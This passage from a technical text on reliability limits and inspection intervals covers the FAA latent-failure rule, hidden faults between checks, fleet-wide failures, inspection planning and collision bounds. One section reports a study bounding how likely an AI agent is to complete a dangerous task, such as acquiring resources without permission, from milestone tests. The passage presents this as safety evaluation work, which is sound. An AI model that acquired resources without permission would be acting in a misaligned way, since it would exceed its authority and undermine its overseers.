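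Gabriel, Hildebrandt and Menck (2016), in *PFD Calculation Considering Imperfect Proof Tests*, call the assumption of a perfect test overly optimistic for many applications. Their formulas allow for quick partial tests, regular tests every few years, and a full overhaul or replacement, typically after 15 to 20 years. They note that manufacturers rarely publish the share of faults their tests find. An operator of a learned policy faces the same difficulty, because monthly tests on dry floors will never find a fault that matters only on wet ones.

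### An aircraft rule that limits more than the average

In 2024 the US aviation regulator amended its rule on aircraft systems, 14 CFR 25.1309. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) contains the new text. One part covers catastrophes that take two failures, where either one could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that further protection is impractical and must also meet two limits:

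- Once any one hidden failure is present, the average probability of a catastrophe from further failures must be "remote", which means on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less.
- For each failure that could complete the catastrophe, the probabilities of the hidden failures that could combine with it must add up to no more than 1/1000.

These limits apply on top of the usual average of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophe.

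The FAA's accompanying guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, gives the probability of a hidden failure as its failure rate multiplied by its exposure time. This product, λτ, is the probability at the end of the interval, so the 1/1000 limit effectively caps the peak probability, although the FAA does not describe it that way.

In one of the FAA's worked examples, a hidden failure arises at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and mechanics check for it every 1,000 hours. A second failure, which would be catastrophic in combination with the first, has a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ on a 2.5-hour flight. The probability of both is only 10⁻⁹ per flight, but the design is unacceptable because the hidden failure's probability reaches 0.004 between checks, above the limit of 0.001. Mechanics would have to check every 250 hours to meet that limit.

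The rule applies the 1/1000 limit to a narrower class of hidden failures than the FAA first proposed, and the agency moved the wider application into guidance. The rule's calculations also rely on failure rates from the service history of similar parts, which an operator of a new learned policy does not have. The warehouse can still use the rule's structure, which limits both how likely an unnoticed fault is and how dangerous the system becomes while the fault is present.

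### A policy that becomes less safe between checks

Suppose the vehicle fails with probability p₀ per trip after a check. On each trip there is a small probability μ of an unnoticed change, such as a scratched lens or a faulty software update, which raises the failure probability to p₁ until the next check. By trip i, the change has happened with probability of about μi. Summing over the interval gives an average of μn²/2 trips after a change, so

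expected failures ≈ n × p₀ + (p₁ − p₀) × μn²/2.

For example, let p₀ be 10⁻⁶, p₁ be 10⁻³ and μ be 10⁻⁵. The first term is 0.006. The chance of a change during the month is about 6%, and an average of 3,000 trips follow a change, with three expected failures. The second term is therefore 0.18, or 30 times the first. An operator who assumed that the rate measured at the check would last all month would calculate a risk of 0.6%, but the true risk of at least one failure is about 5.4%. This risk is lower than the expected number of failures because failures after a change tend to come several at a time.

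More frequent checks reduce only the second term. Checking twice a month instead of once lowers the expected number of failures from 0.186 to 0.096 a month, and checking daily lowers it to 0.012. No schedule can bring it below 0.006, because a check does not improve a policy that has not changed.

The formula assumes that nobody reacts to a failure before the next check. This is plausible for failures that the vehicle logs as successes. After a collision, the operator would stop the vehicle at once, so the relevant risk is that the first collision happens before the next check.

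### The time from fault to harm

Maintenance engineers use the term delay time for the period between the moment when a fault becomes detectable and the moment when it does harm. A check can prevent the harm only if it falls within this period. If the failure probability after a change is a constant p₁ per trip, the delay averages 1/p₁ trips. If the change can happen at any point in the interval with equal probability, the share of changes that cause a failure before the next check is

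1 − [1 − e^(−p₁n)]/(p₁n).

| Interval | Average delay of half a day (p₁ = 10⁻²) | Average delay of 5 days (p₁ = 10⁻³) | Average delay of 50 days (p₁ = 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 98% | 83% | 25% |
| 5 days | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 1 day | 57% | 9% | 1% |
| 20 trips | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |

Monthly checks work reasonably well against faults that take months to do harm, such as gradual brake wear, but they are almost useless against a software update that makes the vehicle fail on one trip in 100. If the interval between checks equals the average delay between a change and the harm it causes, 37% of changes do harm before the next check, so the interval has to be several times shorter than that delay.

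If the check consists of test trips, the tester needs about 3/p₁ of them to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure after a change. That is three times the average delay, so a vehicle in service would usually fail before a single test vehicle had made enough trips to reveal the fault. The tester can avoid this problem by using a good simulator or many test vehicles. Inspecting the cause directly is often easier, because a mechanic can see a scratched lens before it causes a crash.

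The FAA considers periodic checks for hidden failures undesirable where reliable monitoring is practical. Where such monitoring is impractical, it prefers short automatic checks, such as a self-test at power-up or before the first flight of the day, to maintenance at long intervals. Similarly, a warehouse vehicle could test its emergency brake every morning. The brake's check interval would then be 200 trips, while the operator would still check the policy monthly.

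### Fleets that share one policy

Many operators run the same policy on every vehicle. Suppose a warehouse has 100 vehicles and each has a 1% chance of failing during the month. The expected number of failed vehicles is one, whether or not the failures are related.

If the vehicles fail independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one fails, but the chance that ten or more fail is less than one in ten million. If they can only fail together, for example because of the same faulty update, there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail, and otherwise none do. The interval risk is much lower in the second case, but a failure could be far worse for the warehouse. A fleet operator therefore needs a separate limit on the probability that many vehicles fail at once.

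Sharing a policy also weakens the evidence from testing. In one month, 298 vehicles could complete the 298 failure-free intervals needed to certify a 1% interval risk. But if they all run the same software in a dry December, their records are weak evidence of how vehicles will perform in a humid July or with the next software version. Staggering updates helps with both problems. If the operator installs a new version on five vehicles first, a serious flaw can affect only those five before anyone can notice it.

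Multiplying probabilities can give the wrong answer when events share a cause. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two steps must both succeed. Each succeeds with probability r on a fresh attempt, but a single hidden condition determines both, so the probability that both succeed is r, not r². Similarly, if two safeguards each fail 1% of the time for the same reason, they fail together 1% of the time instead of 0.01%. Limiting each safeguard's average failure rate does not prevent this, because the second is certain to fail once the first has failed.

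### Damage that carries over from one attempt to the next

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues studied tests of whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources without permission. Testers often split such a task into milestones, start the agent at each one and count its successes. Here, the developer wants to bound the probability that the agent succeeds.

They recalculated the results of a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, in which an agent failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. They asked how many attempts the agent could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. Each try at a single milestone counted as one attempt.

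The clean record is enough for 169 attempts if the agent has to start again from the beginning after a failed attempt, but for only 10 if it keeps its progress.

The gap is so large because an agent that has to start again needs four successes in a row, while an agent that keeps its progress needs any four. If all four milestones are equally hard, the highest success probability consistent with 40 failures at this confidence level is 8.8%. The probability of four successes in a row is then 0.088⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁵. In 169 attempts, such a run could begin at 166 points, so the total risk is at most about 1%. For an agent that keeps its progress, the risk is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven.

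Persistent damage has the same effect in a warehouse. Suppose a rack collapses after two impacts, and the vehicle hits it on one trip in 100,000. If someone repaired the rack after every trip without a hit, only hits on two consecutive trips could bring it down, and the risk over 6,000 trips would be about 6 × 10⁻⁷. If nobody repairs the rack until the monthly check, any two hits before then are enough, and the risk is about 0.17%, nearly 3,000 times as high. Simulating single trips that each start with an undamaged rack would not reveal this difference.

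The figures of 169 and 10 depend on the model's assumption that the agent cannot skip milestones and that its success probability, whatever has happened before, never exceeds the one in the test. The clean record does not test this assumption. A milestone may be easier for an agent that reaches it on its own than for one that testers place there, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier research in which milestone-based estimates understated the success rate for the full task.

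### Choosing the interval

Suppose an operator wants to limit the risk of a collision to 5% over a year of 72,000 trips. Design evidence and simulation support a collision probability of 10⁻⁷ per trip while the vehicle is in good condition. The probability of an unnoticed change is 10⁻⁶ per trip, and after a change the vehicle collides on one trip in 1,000. The table shows the approximate yearly risk for different intervals.

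| Interval | Every check finds the change | Each check finds half of changes | Every check finds the change, but one in 1,000 also introduces a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6.7% | 7.3% | 7.9% |
| 10 days | 4.8% | 6.3% | 7.9% |
| 4 days | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| 1 day | 1.4% | 2.4% | 7.9% |

With perfect checks, an interval of ten days is short enough. If each check finds only half of the changes, the operator needs to check about every four days.

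A check can introduce a fault, for example if a mechanic leaves a sensor loose. If such a fault is as dangerous as the others and the next check finds it, more frequent checks reduce the risk only if the probability of introducing a fault per check is below μ/p₁. In the last column, both values are one in 1,000, so the interval makes no difference. At higher probabilities, checking more often makes the vehicle less safe. For this reason, the FAA allows longer intervals where complex work on the flight line would increase the risk of incorrect maintenance.

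An operator can choose an interval as follows:

1. Define the harm and set a ceiling over a fixed period, such as a year. A ceiling per interval would allow more harm each year as the intervals became shorter. For a fleet, also set a limit on many vehicles failing together.

2. Calculate the risk that checks cannot reduce, using an upper bound on p₀ and not the observed rate. In the example this is 72,000 × 10⁻⁷, or 0.7% a year. If this part alone exceeds the ceiling, the operator has to improve the policy or reduce the number of trips.

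3. List the changes that could go unnoticed, and estimate how often each occurs, how dangerous it is and what share of cases the check would find. Rare changes require pooled records. Green and Bell describe a calculation based on 750 devices over ten years, which had 14 dangerous failures between them, or one in every 536 device-years. To support a μ of 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence, the warehouse would need about 500 vehicle-months without a change. A fleet of 20 would take just over two years to collect them, if changes affected the vehicles independently and the checks would have found them.

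4. Calculate the yearly risk for several intervals, including missed faults, faults that the checks introduce and damage that accumulates. Choose the longest interval that meets the ceiling with some margin. Different parts can have different intervals, and a policy can also choose inspection times based on the vehicle's condition.

5. Calculate the probability of a hidden fault at the end of the interval as well as the average. With a ten-day interval it reaches 0.2% in the example. If the operator adopted the 1/1000 limit from the aircraft rule, the interval would have to be five days.

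6. Repeat the calculation with pessimistic values. If a change made the vehicle collide on one trip in 100 instead of one in 1,000, the ten-day interval would give a yearly risk of 7.6%, and the operator would need daily checks to get back to 4.8%. If no practical interval is short enough, the operator needs a safer design or a monitor that detects the change during operation. Any known change, such as new software or a different rack layout, should end the interval immediately.

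## Planning inspections and repairs under a reliability limit

With a fixed interval, every vehicle waits equally long for its next check, regardless of the last result. An operator can often do better by basing the wait on that result, for example by checking doubtful brakes again after a week and new ones after two months. The rule for these decisions is itself a policy, whose actions are to inspect, repair, replace or do nothing. Engineers can write it by hand or train it by trial and error. Either way, it usually has to act without access to the equipment's true condition.

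### Acting on a belief about hidden wear

The usual model for this problem is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The policy receives only observations, such as inspection readings, whose probabilities depend on the hidden state. It uses these observations to compute a belief, which is a probability for each possible state.

Suppose the warehouse vehicle's brakes are either sound or worn. Sound brakes have a 6% chance of becoming worn during a month, and worn brakes stay worn until someone replaces them. An inspection flags 85% of worn brakes, but it also flags 5% of sound ones. If b is the probability that the brakes are worn at the start of a month, the probability at the end is

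b + (1 − b) × 0.06.

For new brakes, b is 0 and the result is 6%. Bayes' theorem then combines this with the inspection reading:

P(worn | flagged) = (0.85 × 0.06) / (0.85 × 0.06 + 0.05 × 0.94) = 52%

P(worn | passed) = (0.15 × 0.06) / (0.15 × 0.06 + 0.95 × 0.94) = 1%

The new belief is the starting point for the next month. Brakes that passed have a 6.9% chance of being worn a month later, compared with 11.6% if nobody had inspected them.

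Andriotis and Papakonstantinou (2020), in *Deep reinforcement learning driven inspection and maintenance planning under incomplete information*, point out that the belief contains everything in the past record that matters for future decisions. A planner can therefore treat the belief as the state and use methods for ordinary Markov decision processes. This becomes difficult when the belief is large. Ten parts with five possible conditions each have almost ten million joint conditions, and a full belief needs a probability for each. If the parts wear independently, 50 probabilities are enough.

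An inspection is worth paying for only if its result could change what the operator does next. Suppose worn brakes have a 10% chance of causing an accident in the coming month, an accident costs 1,000 units and new brakes cost 20. Without an inspection, the expected loss from keeping the brakes is 6 units, so the operator keeps them. With an inspection, the operator replaces brakes flagged as worn and keeps the rest, which lowers the expected cost to about 2.9 units. The inspection is worth about 3 units, looking only one month ahead. If new brakes cost 60 units, the operator would keep even flagged brakes, so the inspection would be worth nothing.

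### Limits for a lifetime, a year and the next year

A designer who wants to limit failures under such a policy can choose among at least three limits:

- **Lifetime:** P(failure by year T) ≤ L.
- **Yearly:** P(first failure in year t) ≤ L for every year t, calculated when the system enters service.
- **Conditional:** P(failure in the next year | no failure so far, inspection record) ≤ L, for every year and every possible record.

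A lifetime limit does not restrict when the risk occurs. With a limit of 10% over ten years, a policy could hold the risk at 0.1% a year for nine years, then stop all repairs and run the last year at 9%. The total is 9.8%, which is within the limit. Minimising cost can lead to this policy, because a repair in the last year costs as much as any other but protects the system for only a few months.

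A yearly limit prevents that, but it can understate the danger to a system that is still running. If a new vehicle has a 60% chance of failing within eight years and a 1% chance of failing in year nine, a vehicle that reaches year nine has a 2.5% chance of failing that year.

The conditional limit applies to the operator's own system, given its record. It also limits lifetime risk, since a ceiling of 1% a year keeps the risk over ten years to at most 9.6%.

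### What an average over inspection results can hide

A yearly limit calculated at the outset also averages over inspection results that nobody has seen yet. In the brake example, let sound brakes carry no risk in the coming month. The risk is then about 5% after a flag and 0.1% after a pass. In round numbers, 10% of inspections end in a flag and 90% in a pass, so the average risk is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%.

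A policy that leaves every flagged brake in place therefore meets a 1% ceiling on the average failure probability, even though one vehicle in ten has a 5% probability of failure and the operator knows which ones. Inspection without repair leaves the average practically unchanged. Replacing the flagged brakes lowers it to 0.09%.

The remedy is to apply the limit after each inspection result. The operator then needs an action that brings the failure probability back within the limit whatever the inspection finds, such as replacing the part or taking the vehicle out of service.

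Even this depends on knowing how good the inspection is. If it flags only 50% of worn brakes instead of 85%, the risk after a pass is 0.33%, more than three times the calculated figure. Zhang, Liu and Wu (2025), in *Inspection Policy Optimization for Hierarchical Multistate Systems Under Uncertain Mission Scenarios*, study how confidently an error-prone inspection can show that a system will complete its next mission with the required probability. They choose which parts to inspect, and by which technique, to limit the worst-case regret when the mission's length and demands are uncertain. A warehouse that took this approach would use its inspection time where a result could change whether a vehicle is above or below the ceiling.

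### Inspecting before the risk reaches a threshold

Structural engineers often use a simpler rule and inspect a structure before its yearly failure probability reaches a set threshold. They use a model of crack growth or corrosion to predict that probability for each coming year, and schedule an inspection for the last convenient date before the probability crosses the threshold. After the inspection, they repair any serious damage, update the prediction and schedule the next inspection the same way.

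The rule lengthens the interval each time an inspection finds nothing. Suppose 10% of welds of a certain type are prone to cracking. In the k-th year after a clean inspection, a crack-prone weld fails with a probability of k%, and other welds do not fail. With a threshold of 0.2% a year, the engineer has to inspect a weld after two years. If an inspection finds half of all crack-prone welds, a clean result lowers the probability that the weld is crack-prone from 10% to 5.3%, and the next inspection can wait 3.8 years. After another clean result, the interval is 7.4 years.

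This reasoning is correct if the model is right, but it conflicts with the expectation that old structures need more attention. *Safety and Inspection Planning of Older Installations* describes the same lengthening of intervals on ageing structures and contrasts it with an approach that Norway's petroleum regulator has required in practice for areas past their design fatigue life. That approach requires a set number of opportunities to find a crack before it reaches its critical length, and normally shortens the intervals with age. A clean record is evidence only about the kinds of damage in the model, so it does not justify a long interval if, say, a protective coating is about to wear out.

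A threshold for each part does not limit the risk of the whole system. If 480 independent parts each have a 0.01% chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails is 4.7%. Straub and Faber (2005) noted in *Risk based inspection planning for structural systems* that most procedures until then covered individual components or treated the system in a very simplified way.

### A plan for 480 nuclear pipes

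Bismut, Pandey and Straub (2022), in *Reliability-based inspection and maintenance planning of a nuclear feeder piping system*, applied a conditional limit to a whole system. Their example is a CANDU reactor, a Canadian design, in which 480 feeder pipes carry hot coolant away from the fuel. The flow slowly thins the pipe walls at the bends. A pipe counts as failed when its wall has lost more than 40% of its original 5.5 mm thickness. This regulatory limit includes a safety margin, so a failed pipe does not necessarily leak. The failure goes unnoticed until someone measures the pipe.

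The limit applies to the system's yearly hazard rate, calculated from the record of inspections and replacements. Because failures are hidden, the limit covers only new ones. If the chance that some unmeasured pipe is too thin is already 20% and will rise to 20.8% within a year, the hazard rate is 0.8/80, or 1%.

The pipes share an unknown average wear rate, so measuring some of them gives information about the rest. Before the plant opens, the expected rate is 0.03 mm a year, with a standard deviation just as large. Suppose inspectors measure 140 pipes after three years and find an average loss of 0.18 mm. Under the study's formulas, the expected rate for all 480 pipes rises to about 0.06 mm a year, and the relative uncertainty falls from 100% to about 10%.

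At each inspection campaign, the operator measures some pipes and makes the planned replacements. A program then predicts the highest failure rate before the next campaign. If that rate is above the limit, the operator replaces more pipes one at a time, starting with those most likely to fail, until the predicted rate is within the limit.

Bismut and colleagues modelled one strategy on current industry practice, measuring 140 pipes every three years, and compared it with strategies that a search algorithm had tuned to minimise cost. All the strategies had to meet the ceiling. The costs below cover 25 years, in units of one planned pipe replacement. An unplanned replacement costs five units. The second column is calculated from the ceiling, for a system that stays in service throughout.

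| Yearly ceiling | Highest 25-year risk it allows | Cost of current practice | Cost of tuned strategy, every 3 years | Cost of tuned strategy, best interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 31% | 721 | 351 | 259 (18 years) |
| 1.0% | 22% | 841 | 379 | 378 (4 years) |
| 0.5% | 12% | 891 | 400 | 393 (2 years) |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 1,138 | 629 | 541 (2 years) |

With a three-year interval, the tuned strategies cost about half as much as current practice, mainly because they measured the pipes whose condition was most uncertain and so could plan more replacements in advance. Stricter limits required shorter intervals. For limits above 1.6%, the cheapest strategy was to do nothing for 25 years, because even an untouched system stayed within the limit.

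The cost depends heavily on how well the operator knows the wear rate at the start. When Bismut and colleagues reduced the initial uncertainty about that rate from 100% to 20%, the cost of meeting the 0.1% ceiling with a three-year interval fell from 629 to 215. They also assumed perfect measurements and the same average wear rate for every pipe. In real plants, some pipes thin faster than others, and an average rate would underestimate the risk from those pipes.

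### Learning when to inspect

The pipe strategies had only three adjustable numbers: the interval, the number of pipes to measure and a threshold for planned replacement. Andriotis and Papakonstantinou instead trained neural networks to make the decisions directly from the beliefs. Their simulated system has ten parts and runs for 50 years. Each year, a separate network for each part takes the beliefs about all ten as input and chooses whether to inspect, partly repair or replace its own part. Inspections identify the level of damage correctly 70% to 84% of the time.

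The state includes the money already spent in the current five-year period, and the simulator blocks any action that would exceed the budget, so no run can break this limit. The Lagrangian method handles the risk limit by penalizing unsafe events and adjusting the penalty during training, so that limit holds only on average, over both inspection results and chance.

Andriotis and Papakonstantinou show how to write a lifetime limit on failure probability in this form, by adding 1 to an undiscounted total each time the system enters the failed state. If the system can be repaired and fail again, the expected total is the expected number of failures. This is at least as high as the probability of at least one failure, so limiting it also limits that probability.

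Their experiments replaced that limit with one on the expected discounted cost of damage over the system's life, measured in multiples of the cost of rebuilding the system. A system failure costs at least 52.5 times the rebuild cost, and the discount factor is 0.975 a year. If system failures were the only damage, a limit of 2.75 would allow a failure probability of about 5% with all failures in the first year, or 19% with all of them in the last.

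Without any limits, the learned policy was cheaper than every hand-written strategy tested. The best of those, a version of the threshold rule, cost 42% more. It inspected the parts most likely to fail whenever the system's failure probability passed a tuned value. The learned policy inspected more often than the three best hand-written strategies but cost less overall because it timed repairs better.

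When budgets were tight, the policy cut inspections first, to save money for replacing parts that might fail. This left it with less information about the system when it could also afford fewer repairs. Reducing the five-year budget from 20% to 15% of the rebuild cost raised the risk out of proportion to the money saved. The average failure probability peaked just before each new budget period. In one simulated run, a part failed in year 38 and the policy did not replace it until year 40, when the next budget began.

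A stricter risk limit led to more replacements but hardly any more inspections. When the policy replaces parts often, most of them are in good condition, so inspecting them adds little. At limits below twice the rebuild cost, the policy replaced parts so often that Andriotis and Papakonstantinou considered it unrealistic.

A learned inspection policy is not necessarily cautious. *Reinforcement Learning for Structural Health Monitoring based on Inspection Data* (Pfingstl, Schoebel and Zimmermann, 2021) trained three policies to decide when to inspect a part and when to retire it. The training data were crack growth measurements from 47 metal specimens, and the policies were tested on 21 others.

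| Method | Inspections | Load cycles of useful life wasted | Failures among 21 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained directly | 0 | 760,000 | 0 |
| Nearest-neighbour model | 92 | 144,000 | 0 |
| Neural network fitted to a table of learned values | 320 | 153,000 | 4 |

The policy that never inspected had no failures because it retired every part early. The policy that inspected most was the only one with failures, because it started inspecting too late to catch the fastest-growing cracks. Pfingstl and colleagues think that policy's network could not represent the sudden drop in value when a crack nears failure. The sample is also small, so even a policy with no failures in 21 parts has an upper bound of 13% on its failure probability at 95% confidence.

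### Forbidding failure and pricing it

All three of those policies learned from a penalty for failure, without a reliability limit. *Planning or Learning* (Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat, Hitachi, September 2026) compares this approach with a planner that is required to prevent every failure. The study simulates six bearings, using recordings of real ones that lasted between 515 and 2,803 ten-second steps. One crew can service one bearing per step, at a cost of 25, and a serviced bearing is as good as new. Each simulation lasts 8,000 steps.

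At every step, the planner searches for the cheapest schedule over the next 20 steps in which no bearing fails. It carries out the first action and then plans again. The two learned policies use the standard methods DQN and PPO and receive a penalty for each failure. The table gives average results for the version in which a serviced bearing repeats its first life exactly.

| Penalty per failure | Planner: cost | Planner: failures | DQN: cost | DQN: failures | PPO: cost | PPO: failures |
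|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49,176 | 0 | 8,134 | 6.0 | 15,918 | 5.2 |
| 500 | 49,176 | 0 | 10,534 | 6.0 | 32,973 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 49,176 | 0 | 13,534 | 6.0 | 25,330 | 5.1 |
| 5,000 | 49,176 | 0 | 37,534 | 6.0 | 47,427 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 49,176 | 0 | 66,856 | 5.7 | 54,780 | 1.2 |

DQN let nearly all six bearings fail at every penalty level. Lee and colleagues suggest discounting as a plausible explanation, though they do not prove it. Their discount factor of 0.99 gives an effective planning horizon of about 100 steps, much shorter than the bearings' lifetimes. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 made little difference.

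The way Lee and colleagues calculate costs explains much of the table, even without discounting. A bearing costs 1 for every step it runs and earns nothing, so a bearing that fails saves money by no longer running. Running all six until they fail costs 7,534, and six penalties of 5,000 bring the total to 37,534, which is exactly DQN's cost in that row. Keeping all six running for the whole simulation costs about 48,000 before any servicing. Letting every bearing fail is therefore cheaper than the planner's schedule until the penalty reaches about 6,900. Lee and colleagues kept the version of each learned policy that had the lowest total cost in evaluation.

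DQN did worse than the planner by its own measure only at a penalty of 10,000. Discounting does not fully explain that result either, because the policy takes each bearing's remaining life as an input. When a bearing is one step from failure, a service costing 25 avoids a penalty of 10,000 that discounting has barely reduced.

Lee and colleagues stress that the planner and the learned policies were solving different problems. The planner had no failures because its rules forbade them, which does not show that planning is better than learning. A fairer test, which they did not run, would compare the planner with a policy trained under a limit on failures. They did try two simpler ways to reduce the learned policies' failures. Multiplying the penalty by ten during training had no consistent effect. Forcing the policy to service a bearing whenever any had less than a quarter of its life left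 reduced failures but usually raised costs, and it eliminated failures in only one of 20 settings.

The planner also used each bearing's exact remaining life. A real operator has only an uncertain estimate of it, and if every schedule carries some risk, a planner that forbids all failures will find no schedule. It would have to limit the probability of failure instead.

### Calculating the risk of a learned maintenance policy

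When an operator can see the condition of the structures and the model is small enough, they can calculate a learned policy's failure probability exactly. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) does this for a neural network that plans maintenance for three bridges over 20 years. Each bridge has a condition from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed). Every year the network chooses between doing nothing, minor maintenance, major maintenance and replacement for each bridge, within a budget that renews every four years.

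The technique is called probabilistic model checking. The program starts from the initial state, computes the network's action there, and adds every state that could follow, with its probability. It repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. It then computes each state's failure probability from those of the states that could follow, as in Lu and Yi's recursion. The result is the exact risk under the model, with no sampling error, so it needs no confidence level. Because the program follows only the actions the network chooses, it examined 27,856 of the full model's 156,579 states and about 227,000 of its 51 million transitions.

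The learned policy had a 3.55% chance of letting a bridge fail within 20 years, while the best possible policy has a failure probability of zero on the same budget. The learned policy almost never spent its whole budget, so lack of money does not explain the difference. Its choices were also too sensitive to the condition of the first bridge, which affected them more than the condition of the second even when only the second was in poor condition.

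Gross then made the network behave as if it were always in the last four years of the plan, and the failure probability rose to 7.5%. The policy had learned to neglect the bridges towards the end, when a failure would reduce its reward only slightly. This weakness of a lifetime objective can't be seen from the single figure of 3.55%. The same calculation could also give the risk over the next year from every state, which an operator would need to apply a conditional limit.

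The result depends on the model's assumptions. Gross made up many of the deterioration rates and advises caution about the absolute figures. In the model, a neglected bridge loses at most one condition level a year, so a good bridge cannot collapse suddenly, which helps explain how the best policy can avoid failure altogether. The model also assumes that the true condition of every bridge is known, although Gross cites evidence that inspectors' ratings of the same component can differ by several points. With uncertain ratings, the program would have to track every belief state the policy could reach, and the number of those grows quickly with each inspection.

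## Proofs that cover every moment between checks

Gross's bridge calculation updates each bridge's condition once a year, which is often enough because bridges decay slowly. But a moving vehicle can enter and leave danger within a fraction of a second. If its controller reads its position ten times a second, the vehicle can cut the corner of a forbidden zone between two readings without any violation appearing in the log. Interval risk has to include such events, so a proof that limits it has to cover the time between readings as well as the readings themselves.

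### What a look at the end misses

Suppose the warehouse vehicle drifts sideways at random and nothing steers it back. Its sideways position then follows Brownian motion, a continuous random path that is always equally likely to move left or right. After one minute the standard deviation of its position is 10 cm, and a forbidden zone begins 30 cm to the left of where it started. The chance that the vehicle is in the zone at the end of the minute is 0.135%. The chance that it enters the zone at any time during the minute is exactly twice that, 0.27%.

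The reason is known as the reflection principle. Consider every path that reaches the edge of the zone, and stop each one at the moment it first touches. From there, the vehicle is as likely to move left as right, so every continuation that ends inside the zone has an equally likely mirror image that ends outside it. Half of the paths that touch the edge therefore end inside. Any path that ends inside must have touched the edge on the way, so

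P(enters at any time) = 2 × P(inside at the end).

The factor of two holds only without drift. If the vehicle also moves steadily towards the zone by a distance m during the period, the probability of entering is

Φ((m − d)/s) + e^(2md/s²) × Φ((−m − d)/s).

Here d is the distance to the zone, s is the standard deviation at the end, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. When m is zero, this reduces to the reflection principle. If the vehicle drifts 10 cm away from the zone, m is −10, and the probability of entering falls to 0.0088%. The probability of being inside at the end falls by a larger factor, to 0.0032%. Steering away therefore makes entries rarer, but a check at the end misses a larger share of them.

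A vehicle can't stay safe for long if nothing corrects its drift. The standard deviation of its position grows with the square root of time, so its chance of entering the zone is 32% after nine minutes and about 99% after 30 days. A useful bound for the whole interval needs a controller that corrects errors and a proof that accounts for those corrections.

### Collision bounds for a planned path

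The simplest way to estimate the collision risk of a planned path is to add up the collision probabilities at a series of instants. This sum misses collisions between instants if they are far apart, and counts the same collision many times if they are close together.

Patil and Tanaka (2022), in *Upper Bounds for Continuous-Time End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation*, used the reflection principle to avoid both errors. Their robot follows a path made of straight segments and does not correct its deviations, which therefore follow Brownian motion. For each segment, they replace the obstacle with a flat wall through its nearest point and treat everything beyond the wall as obstacle. Only movement towards the wall then matters, and the probability of crossing it during the segment is

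P(beyond it at the start) + 2 × P(short of it at the start and beyond it at the end).

Adding up the probabilities for each segment gives an upper bound for the whole path. This bound is tighter than one that Ariu and colleagues proposed in 2017, which also counted crossings from before the robot reached each segment. Patil and Tanaka's second-order bound is even tighter. It subtracts a cautious estimate of the probability that the robot crosses the walls in two neighbouring segments, because the plain sum counts such runs twice.

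They compared the methods on 100 paths through random obstacles. The average collision probability in simulation was 0.27. In the table, a higher sampling rate means more closely spaced instants, and "too low" means more than a small tolerance below the simulated value.

| Method | Average estimate | Paths where the estimate was too low | Computing time per path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over instants, rate 5 | 0.13 | 72% | 0.14 s |
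| Sum over instants, rate 10 | 0.27 | 41% | 0.26 s |
| Sum over instants, rate 100 | 3.25 | 0% | 2.87 s |
| Ariu and colleagues | 1.24 | 0% | 1.39 s |
| First-order bound | 0.93 | 0% | 1.47 s |
| Second-order bound | 0.55 | 0% | 2.23 s |
| 100,000 simulated runs | 0.27 | – | 101.5 s |

The sum at rate 10 was right on average but too low on 41% of paths, so a designer could not rely on it for any particular path. The second-order bound was never too low, but on average it was about twice the true risk. The proof requires known obstacles, noise of known and constant strength, and a robot that does not react to its own errors, so it does not cover a vehicle that steers back towards its path.

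Frey, Steiner and How (2020), in *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling*, allow for steering, imperfect sensors and more complicated motion. They divide the trip into short intervals and count only the probability that enters a collision:

estimated risk = Σ P(safe at the start of interval i, and in collision at some time during it).

A robot that spends ten intervals inside an obstacle now counts once instead of ten times. The analysis treats the drift and noise as constant within each interval, so the formula for a drifting path gives the crossing probability.

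In tests on a simulated car, 100 paths planned without a risk limit had an average risk of 26% in simulation, 36% by this method and 324% by the simple sum. For 50 paths planned to keep the risk below 10%, the averages were 3.2%, 3.8% and 52%. The method took about a third of a second per path, compared with 39 seconds for 1,000 simulated runs.

This is an estimate, not a strict bound, because it approximates the car's position with a bell curve and leaves out a term that appeared negligible in the experiments. It was clearly too low on 8% of the first set of paths and 14% of the second. Some of those shortfalls may come from errors in the comparison, since 1,000 runs measure a risk of 3.2% only to within about one percentage point.

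The right calculation also depends on what causes the error. Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi (2023), in *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path*, show that if collisions at different instants are treated as independent, the estimated risk for the whole path approaches 100% as the instants get closer together. With a collision probability of 0.1% at each instant, the estimated risk for the same 80-second trip is 55% at ten instants a second and 99.97% at a hundred.

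According to Paiola and colleagues, independence is a reasonable assumption for falling debris or a stream of people, but not for a fixed pillar whose position is uncertain. If there is a 0.1% chance that a warehouse rack is far enough from its mapped position to cause a collision, the chance of that collision is 0.1% for one trip and still 0.1% for the month. Treating the month's 6,000 trips as independent would put the monthly chance at 99.8%.

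### Margins for controllers that act at sampling times

An engineer who knows how fast a distance can change does not need probabilities to cover the time between two measurements. If the distance between a vehicle and the nearest obstacle can shrink by at most 2 metres a second, and the controller measures it every 0.1 seconds, it can shrink by at most 0.2 metres between measurements. As long as every measured distance is more than 0.2 metres, the vehicle cannot have hit anything in between.

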